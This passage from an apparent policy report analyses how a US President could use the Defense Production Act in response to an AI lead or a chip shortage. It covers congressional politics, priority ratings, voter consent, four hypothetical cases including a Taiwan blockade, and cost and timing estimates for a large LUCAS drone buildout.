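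Democrats have promised close oversight of the Pentagon's contracts and investments since January 2025. One likely subject is MP Materials, a rare earth mining company. In July 2025 it announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which positioned the department to become its largest shareholder. According to the company's filings, the purchase was made under section 303. The Congressional Research Service notes that this section does not explicitly authorize buying shares, and some members have asked for the legal basis. A President who responded to an AI lead by taking a stake in a chipmaker would face the same question from less friendly committees.

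He would also have to deal with several committees. The House Financial Services and Senate Banking committees are responsible for the DPA, the appropriations committees write the spending bills, and the armed services committees write defense policy. A senator could support the act's renewal in one committee and oppose its funding in another.

Much of the Democratic resistance in late 2026 was about Iran. Four senators said on November 12 that any stopgap must restrict spending on the war, according to Trapnell. They might have voted differently on a program to defend against Chinese AI. But Congress would have to trust the officials running it, and the House had blocked an attempt to impeach Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth by only 211 votes to 204.

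### What compulsion would add

Private companies already invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, far more than the Pentagon's DPA request, so the government would add little by ordering them to build data centers. Compulsion would mostly change who gets scarce inputs first. The companies that gained would usually consent, and those that had to wait would have a reason to resist:

| Input | What compulsion could add | Who would gain | Who would lose |
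|---|---|---|---|
| Power equipment | Earlier delivery to chosen sites | Military bases and favored data centers | Utilities and builders next in line |
| Chips | More computing capacity for defense users | Military AI programs and their suppliers | Other cloud customers and smaller AI developers |
| Drones | Parts ahead of civilian buyers | Drone makers with military contracts | Makers of commercial drones |
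| Skilled labor | Almost nothing directly | Companies with well-funded projects | Builders competing for the same workers |

Priority ratings are weakest for labor because section 101 excludes contracts of employment. The government can move a data center's transformer order ahead of a hospital's, but it cannot order the electricians wiring the hospital to work at the data center. The data center could offer them higher wages, with or without a rating. The government might do more by paying to train new electricians, though they need years to qualify.

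The government's main advantage with drones is that it is a large buyer. A company will build a bigger drone factory if it expects to sell the drones for several years, and the $53.6 billion request was meant to provide those orders. An instruction to put military drones first would do little for a factory that makes few other kinds.

Section 707 of the DPA protects a company from damages claims by customers whose orders it delays to obey a government order. The circuit-board factory therefore has little reason to fight an ordinary rated order, since it is paid its usual price. The car company has the stronger grievance, but it can't recover its losses from the factory, so it would be more likely to complain to Congress. A lawsuit is more plausible if the government demands something that threatens a company's business, as with Anthropic's terms for Claude.

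Defense companies have recently lobbied against government conditions. More than three dozen trade groups asked Congress to drop a Senate provision that could restrict defense companies' stock buybacks, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*. Congress wants companies to put more money into production, while the companies want to decide how much of their profit goes to shareholders. The same problem slowed mobilization in 1940.

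The ban on Chinese parts is an even closer test because it covers printed circuit boards. From January 1, 2027, the Pentagon may not buy these boards, rare earth magnets or certain other materials from China. RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026), an opinion article, accuses defense trade associations of trying to delay the bans after years of warning, and says large contractors won an extra year in 2023. One technology trade group has argued that its members cannot comply in time because the government has not issued the detailed rules. But according to the article, the same group spent years opposing those rules.

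The paper openly favors the bans, but the dispute shows how industry can slow a policy without suing. An American circuit-board factory would gain from the bans because missile makers could no longer buy from a Chinese supplier, while the missile makers might have to pay more and test new boards. If defense companies take years to give up Chinese parts in their own weapons, a request to reorganize production around an uncertain AI lead would probably meet similar delays.

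The AI companies have more reason than most to be wary, because several have called for slower development. In September 2026, after the year's safety incidents, AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on how they control their systems. The accord shows that they will cooperate with the President when they can set some of the terms, but it gives little indication of how they would react to an order to hand over computing capacity. A company that wants everyone to slow down might welcome government control of a rival's chips, but would probably fight to keep its own.

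### What the government has asked of voters

Officials have promised voters cheaper or more plentiful goods from most uses of the DPA since 2022. In the autumn of 2026 Vice President Vance presented the Texas refinery project as a way to lower transportation costs as well as supply the military. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican in a close race, complained about his state's utility rates in arguing for the Constitution pipeline. His Democratic opponent, Cait Conley, also promised lower costs, through renewable energy and more accountability from utilities. Roll Call found references to reducing energy costs in many of the announcements.

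These campaign arguments are imperfect evidence of what voters believed, but they show that politicians in both parties expected electricity bills to matter. A President who wanted to send transformers to data centers first would be asking the same voters to accept slower repairs or higher bills, and could not defend that as a way to save them money, at least in the short run.

The Senate's main permitting bill would let the AI industry build faster on the condition that households do not pay for it. Two Republicans and two Democrats announced the bill on September 30, 2026, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). It would speed up environmental reviews and new power lines, and require data centers to pay the transmission costs their demand creates. For example, if a utility built a $100 million line only to serve a data center, the data center would pay for all of it, instead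 of 200,000 households paying $500 each.

The bill would also give opponents of a project 150 days to bring certain lawsuits and limit who could bring some of them. This would weaken local opponents in court but might make them angrier. Federal money cannot settle every local dispute. New York officials have opposed the Constitution pipeline, and a finding that natural gas is essential to national defense does not change their minds.

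Asking for sacrifice also requires officials to admit that something is wrong. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that in June 2026, while Trump was using the DPA to address limits on munitions production, Hegseth dismissed talk of a shortage as a "manufactured story" and called American stockpiles "great." He had told Congress in April that replacing the weapons used against Iran could take "months to years." A government at war has good reasons not to publicize its weaknesses, but a public that hears the stockpiles are great will not see why it should accept delays.

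AI would make this problem worse, because Trump has already dismissed fears of a machine takeover. He could still warn that a Chinese system had become dangerous, since someone can dismiss a takeover and still worry about Chinese missiles. But people would find the warning easier to believe if he and his officials had not been reassuring them about AI in general.

Opinion polls would help only if their questions stated the risk or sacrifice involved. The 1940 question about helping England mentioned the risk of war. The equivalent today would be to ask whether people would accept a higher electricity bill, or a six-month wait for a car, to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. Someone could consistently want the country to win that race, want strict rules for AI companies and oppose a data center nearby. The midterms did not separate those views, since voters were also judging a war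 and the price of fuel.

### Closer to consent than in 1940, or further away?

Consent for an AI buildout is arguably closer than consent for rearmament was in 1940. Many Americans then hoped to stay out of a distant war, and as late as August 1941 the House voted to keep draftees in service by a margin of one. Today many members of both parties already regard China as a rival. Restrictions on Chinese parts began in Trump's first term, Congress extended them in 2021, and Trump tightened them again in July 2026. The government also doesn't have to persuade companies that AI is worth building, whereas Roosevelt had to use public money to overcome manufacturers' fear of being left with empty factories.

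The opposing argument is that Americans in 1940 did not distrust airplanes themselves. The AI break-ins of 2026 and the calls for restraint from inside the industry, however, gave people reason to distrust AI. A voter who considers AI dangerous may see a Chinese lead as a reason for an agreement with China rather than for more American data centers. He may also object to waiting for electricity while some of the world's richest companies get it first. Rearmament enriched companies too, but the government got ships and planes that it owned and controlled.

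Both arguments seem right about different measures. Fear of China probably makes level 1 easier, particularly for circuit boards, magnets and missile parts, because members of Congress can vote for factories in their own districts and say they are reducing dependence on a rival. But the unresolved budget shows that Congress can broadly agree about China and still disagree about who pays or whether to trust the President with the money. Ratings for weapons programs need no new consent as long as Congress renews the act.

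Public distrust of AI would matter most if civilians had to wait for goods. People who fear China might accept rationing for missiles, whose purpose is plain, but they would be much less likely to accept rationing of electrical transformers for data centers. The President's safest course would be to describe the program as missile defense or power grid protection and mention AI as little as possible. That might win votes in Congress, but it would also make it harder for anyone outside the government to tell whether an AI lead had prompted the program.

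## Four hypothetical cases

What a President could achieve by calling an AI program missile defense would depend on what Congress and the public could see for themselves. In the four cases below, a lead in AI or a shortage of AI chips arises early in 2027 without any attack on the United States. Each case assumes that Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force after December 11, 2026. The levels exclude measures the government would have taken anyway, such as the Pentagon's routine rated orders.

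| Case | Highest likely level within 6 months | Within 24 months | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States is openly a year ahead | No new use | 1 | Energy and textile findings of 2026 |
| A rival demonstrates a weapon the United States cannot match | 2, for a few programs | 2, with much more money at level 1 | Sputnik, 1957–1958 |
| Secret, disputed intelligence puts a rival ahead | Orders for information, milder than 1 | 2, for one or two programs | The ICBM decision of 1955 |
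| A blockade of Taiwan cuts off advanced chips | 2, by allocating chips | 3, limited to electronics | Korea, 1950–1951 |

These levels are judgments. Someone else could read the same history and reasonably move most of them up or down by one.

### An open American lead

Suppose an American company releases a model that no Chinese developer can match for a year, and nobody uses it in an attack. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months.

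People in Beijing would probably be the most alarmed. Counterintelligence officers in Washington would worry that China might steal the model's weights, and some military planners would worry about wasting the year. Most voters would hear only that their country was winning.

The law would not be much of an obstacle. In February 2026, Trump gave makers of military uniforms and textiles access to Title III money. According to NCTO's *U.S. Textile Industry Applauds Presidential Determination Granting Access To Key Defense Funding* (2026), their trade association had asked for the determination the year before. It argued that supply chains needed to be secure and did not claim that an enemy had better uniforms. A maker of chips for drones could lobby the same way. It might not need a new finding, since Trump's February waiver already covers microelectronics.

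Money would be harder to find. The autumn's energy projects could use more than half of the $1 billion that Congress provided in 2025, and Congress has not acted on the Pentagon's much larger request. Democrats who oppose the request could quote the President's claim that the United States is ahead. AI companies would probably accept federal money but resist any order that came with it.

The most likely result is therefore nothing new within six months and some production incentives within two years, perhaps for chips that let a drone run an AI system without a radio link. This judgment would be wrong if the Pentagon ordered extra weapons on a schedule based on when analysts expected China to catch up. A DX rating for an AI program while the United States was clearly ahead would also be evidence against it.

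### A weapon everyone can see

Suppose China televises an exercise in which 2,000 drones lose all radio contact, divide 40 moving target ships among themselves and hit every one. A month later, American drones fail a similar test.

The Navy, Japan, Taiwan and much of the American public would be alarmed. Commanders would also worry about their defenses, because the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2026 that the United States had lost half to two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025 (Defense Daily, *Pentagon Plans $450 Million Buy For Drone Dominance's 'More Complex' Phase 3*).

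The Pentagon could move an existing drone program from a DO rating to DX within days. The President could also sign a finding that lets drone makers coordinate their plans. The main sentence of his June 2026 finding on munitions followed the statute almost word for word, judging by the quotation in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

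Congress would take longer to provide the money. In October Hegseth asked for $50 billion through budget reconciliation to expand production of autonomous systems, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that the Pentagon's technology chief said the department may have to make "tradeoffs" among its priorities without such a bill. In mid-November, Legal 500 reported, Congress had still not approved even the $67 billion that the administration wanted for operations against Iran. A televised Chinese success might unite the parties more than the Iran war has, because many Democrats object to that war.

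Makers of commercial drones would resist if military orders took their motors and batteries. Some members of Congress would suspect that China had staged the exercise. A President with secret evidence of this might refuse a large program, much as Eisenhower did after Sputnik.

Eisenhower still approved a longer list of top-priority programs within four months of Sputnik, so level 2 is likely here within six months. It would probably remain the highest level after two years, since drones do not use enough steel or copper to force carmakers to cut production. This estimate is too low if the president issues a finding that lets officials divide up the civilian supply of copper or magnets, and too high if drone budgets and ratings have not changed after six months.

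### Intelligence that agencies dispute

Suppose the CIA obtains a memo claiming that a Chinese laboratory has a secret model a year ahead of any American one. Another agency replies that the laboratory's data center uses too little electricity to have trained such a model. Neither agency can publish its evidence.

Perhaps a few dozen officials and the members of Congress they briefed would be alarmed. The officials would probably start by finding out how good unreleased American models were. The President could use section 705 to order AI companies to report this, and could rely on the secret memo when deciding under section 101 that a weapons program was necessary.

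The Pentagon could pay for modest changes with money from programs Congress had already funded. A larger request would mean briefing the appropriations committees, whose members would learn that the agencies disagreed. Much of the resistance would come from inside the government, as it did over the missile program in 1955. AI companies might also fear that details of their unreleased models would leak.

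The ICBM decision suggests the argument could last more than a year. Eisenhower gave the missile top priority 19 months after RAND proposed speeding it up, and he did not need public alarm to do so. An AI program might move faster because software takes less time to develop than missiles, but officials would still have to decide which weapon to put first.

If a leak led a candidate in the 2028 election to accuse the President of hiding a Chinese lead, the dispute might resemble the one over the missile gap, and the government might buy weapons that the evidence did not justify.

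The judgment for the first six months would be too cautious if a defector brought out a working copy of the Chinese model and American tests confirmed the memo's claim. The estimate of Level 2 within two years would be too high if both agencies soon agreed that the memo was fake. If the Pentagon kept new ratings in place after that, the supposed lead was probably not the main reason for them.

### A blockade of Taiwan

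Suppose Chinese ships and aircraft stop all cargo from leaving Taiwan but do not fire on American forces. Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the kind AI systems need, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. The blockade would therefore cut the world's supply of these chips to about a tenth of its normal level.

Estimates of Taiwan's share depend on which chips count as advanced. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* cites the research firm TrendForce, which put the island's share at 68 percent of capacity for a broader group of chips that includes some older designs. At that share, the blockade would leave 320 chips in 1,000. Klingler-Vidra's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (2026) gives another common figure, more than 90 percent, as the share of one company, TSMC. TSMC is Taiwanese but also makes chips abroad,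 so its share is not the same as the island's.

Klingler-Vidra expects the loss of this production to affect the supply and price of many products within days or weeks, so everyone who buys electronics would have reason to worry. Companies would probably stockpile whatever they could find, as households did in 1950.

The President could make the section 101(b) findings within days and begin allocating advanced chips in the civilian market. The facts would support those findings better than in any of the other cases. Existing data centers would keep running, so he could also give the armed forces priority on computing capacity without waiting for new chips.

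Money would do little at first, because chips could not leave Taiwan and new plants would take years to build. TrendForce expected the American share of advanced capacity to rise only from 12 to 17 percent by 2027, even as governments subsidized domestic plants. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term. Taiwan has called moving 40 percent of its chip capacity to the United States impossible, according to a Reuters headline cited by the Stimson Center.

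Cloud companies, phone makers and AI developers would each object to losing chips to the others. But some might ask the government to allocate chips, especially smaller companies that would otherwise be outbid.

Allocating this one product would be level 2. If the blockade lasted and the United States stayed out of the fighting, officials might have to decide how many servers, phones and cars companies could make with the remaining chips. That would be level 3 in electronics, though steel and fuel could stay on the open market. During the Korean War, the US government revived its metals plan about a year after the invasion, so two years would be long enough to reach level 3. Large private stockpiles or a blockade that let air freight through would weaken this prediction.

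A chip shortage would meet the earlier test for a trigger only if officials reserved chips for AI developers to stay ahead of China, or if China had imposed the blockade because it was falling behind.

### The bill for 100,000 drones a year

Suppose Congress responds to the televised exercise by ordering 100,000 long-range attack drones a year. An obvious choice would be LUCAS, an American copy of the Iranian Shahed-136, which flies itself into a target. It has a range of 434 nautical miles and costs between $10,000 and $55,000, according to FlightGlobal's *New low-cost US attack drone offers strike range of over 400nm*. Paul (2026) uses a common estimate of about $35,000 in *Inside LUCAS*.

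At that price, 100,000 drones would cost $3.5 billion a year. The total would be $1 billion at the lowest price and $5.5 billion at the highest.

| Comparison | Amount | The $3.5 billion bill as a share |
|---|---|---|
| DPA money provided in July 2025 | $1 billion | 350% |
| Pentagon's DPA request for fiscal 2027 | $30.4 billion | 11.5% |
| Pentagon's ordinary budget request for fiscal 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 0.3% |
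| 1 percent of GDP | About $320 billion | 1.1% |

The last row assumes an annual GDP of $32 trillion, a round figure that may be slightly low. The economy grew at a 4.3 percent rate in the third quarter of 2026, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026). Even an error of $2 trillion would hardly change the comparison.

The price might not fall as production grows. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, which buys much smaller attack drones, aimed to cut the price from $5,000 to about $3,000, according to dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More*. But the average price stayed at about $5,000, since the program paid about $150 million for the first 30,000 drones and $300 million for the next 60,000, according to Brest (2026), *The US Military's $1 Billion Drone Plan to Take on China*. For the third round, the Pentagon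 planned to spend at least $450 million on about 60,000 drones that could handle harder missions, or about $7,500 each. A similar 50 percent increase would raise the LUCAS bill to about $5.3 billion.

The larger problem is capacity. The Pentagon has chosen five manufacturers, each set up to make about 300 LUCAS drones a month, a former defense official told the Wall Street Journal. *US military deploys low-cost "Lucas" drone built from reverse-engineered Iranian tech* (Jacobs) repeats the figure. Together the five could make about 18,000 a year, while one Russian factory makes as many as 5,500 similar drones a month, or 66,000 a year. The Pentagon also appears to be delivering fewer drones than its manufacturers could make. By early November 2026, it had delivered just over 1,300 one-way attack drones that year to Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East (Newsroom America,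 *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*, 2026). Other commands may have received some too.

Ratings alone could help the five manufacturers get engines and circuit boards for drones that Congress had already funded.

The other 82,000 drones a year would need about $2.9 billion in appropriations, plus money for factories. If the factories cost as much as a full year's drones, an illustrative assumption, the first-year bill would be $7 billion, or 0.6 percent of the Pentagon's ordinary budget request. Trump's February waiver includes aircraft and would probably cover the finding for production incentives. The government owns the LUCAS design, so it could give the plans to new manufacturers without forcing anyone to share them.

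None of this would require a new law, but the government would need one to freeze drone workers' wages, control engine prices or requisition engines from a private warehouse. Officials probably would not want those powers for a program of this size unless one component became extremely scarce.

Shooting down a rival's drones could cost far more than building one's own. A PAC-3 interceptor, a missile fired by the Patriot air-defense system, costs $4 million to $7 million, and manufacturers deliver about 600 a year. Using one against each of the 66,000 drones the Russian factory can make in a year would cost $264 billion to $462 billion and take 110 years of interceptor production. No sensible commander would defend that way, and cheaper defenses already exist, including small interceptor drones and laser-guided rockets. Still, air defense is where a rival's progress could push spending toward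 1 percent of GDP, and a program that large would be much more likely to compete with civilian industry.

### Whether the drones would arrive in time

The hardest test of a buildout is whether it produces new weapons before the rival catches up in AI. The table compares leads of 6, 12 and 24 months with the American record of the 1940s, measuring the time to each step toward full control from the fall of France in June 1940.

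| Step | Time it took | 6-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From ordering new war plants to opening them | 12–17 months | 6–11 months late | Up to 5 months late | 7–12 months to spare |
| Ban on copper in most civilian goods | 16 months | 10 months late | 4 months late | 8 months to spare |
| War Production Board | 19 months | 13 months late | 7 months late | 5 months to spare |
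| Compulsory metals plan | 37 months | 31 months late | 25 months late | 13 months late |

The construction time is a rough estimate, measured from the contracts the government signed in the second half of 1940 to December 1941, when many of the new factories were opening. Modern chip plants can take much longer to build, and a workshop for simple drones might take less time.

Economy-wide control would therefore come too late to use a 6- or 12-month lead, and even a 24-month lead would end before a complete metals plan took effect. During the Korean War, the government needed only about a year to revive that plan, but its officials had run the same system less than ten years earlier, and no one in government today has done so.

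For the drone program, suppose new plants take 15 months to open and the five existing manufacturers together make 1,500 drones a month until then. Total output then rises to 8,333 a month, the rate needed for 100,000 a year. During a 12-month lead, the country would get only 18,000 drones, all from the existing plants. During a 24-month lead, it would get 97,500, with 22,500 from the first 15 months and 75,000 from the last nine.

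These figures are optimistic because they assume Congress provides the money on the first day. If Congress took six months, output during the 24-month lead would fall to 56,500. Such a delay is plausible. Legal 500 said a year-long stopgap law for the Pentagon was a distinct possibility for fiscal 2027, and the autumn's stopgap had already blocked most increases in production.

The leader keeps its drones when its AI lead ends. If the rival starts building factories only after it catches up in AI, the leader may stay ahead in weapons for another year or more. But Travis Metz told Brest that the technology changes so quickly that stored drones soon become outdated. Metz is acting director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that runs the small-drone program. A government with a six-month lead might do better to install new software on the drones it already has.

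AI could change these results by speeding up construction. The next table varies only the time needed to open the new plants.

| Time to open the new plants | Drones made during a 6-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 9,000 | 18,000 | 97,500 |
| 8 months | 9,000 | 45,300 | 145,300 |
| 3 months | 29,500 | 79,500 | 179,500 |

Cutting construction from 15 months to eight would more than double output during a 12-month lead but make no difference to output during a 6-month lead. Opening a factory in three months would require one that arrives nearly ready to run. The Pentagon is testing that idea on a small scale. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) reports that it has given Machina a $9 million contract to prove that the company's robotic manufacturing system can build LUCAS drones at remote locations. Because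 the contract is to prove that the system works, it is weak evidence that the system could soon produce thousands of drones a month.

Faster construction helps less if the country still has to design the weapon. According to Jacobs, LUCAS was only a mock-up when the Biden administration chose it for a program that aimed to field autonomous weapons by August 2024. It first saw combat in February 2026. If officials chose it before the August 2024 deadline, it took at least 18 months to reach combat. Adding 15 months to build large plants gives 33 months, longer than any of the three leads. If AI cut the design stage to three months, the total would be 18 months, which fits only within a 24-month lead. Cutting construction to eight months as well would bring the total to 11 months, just inside a 12-month lead, provided the tests went well.

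The rival might also use AI to speed up its factories, so a faster American plant would not necessarily mean a larger American advantage. Whichever country built faster would also need engines, batteries and warheads sooner. If robots could open a drone plant in three months but its engine supplier needed a year to expand, priority ratings would matter more than they do now, because officials would have to decide who got the engines.
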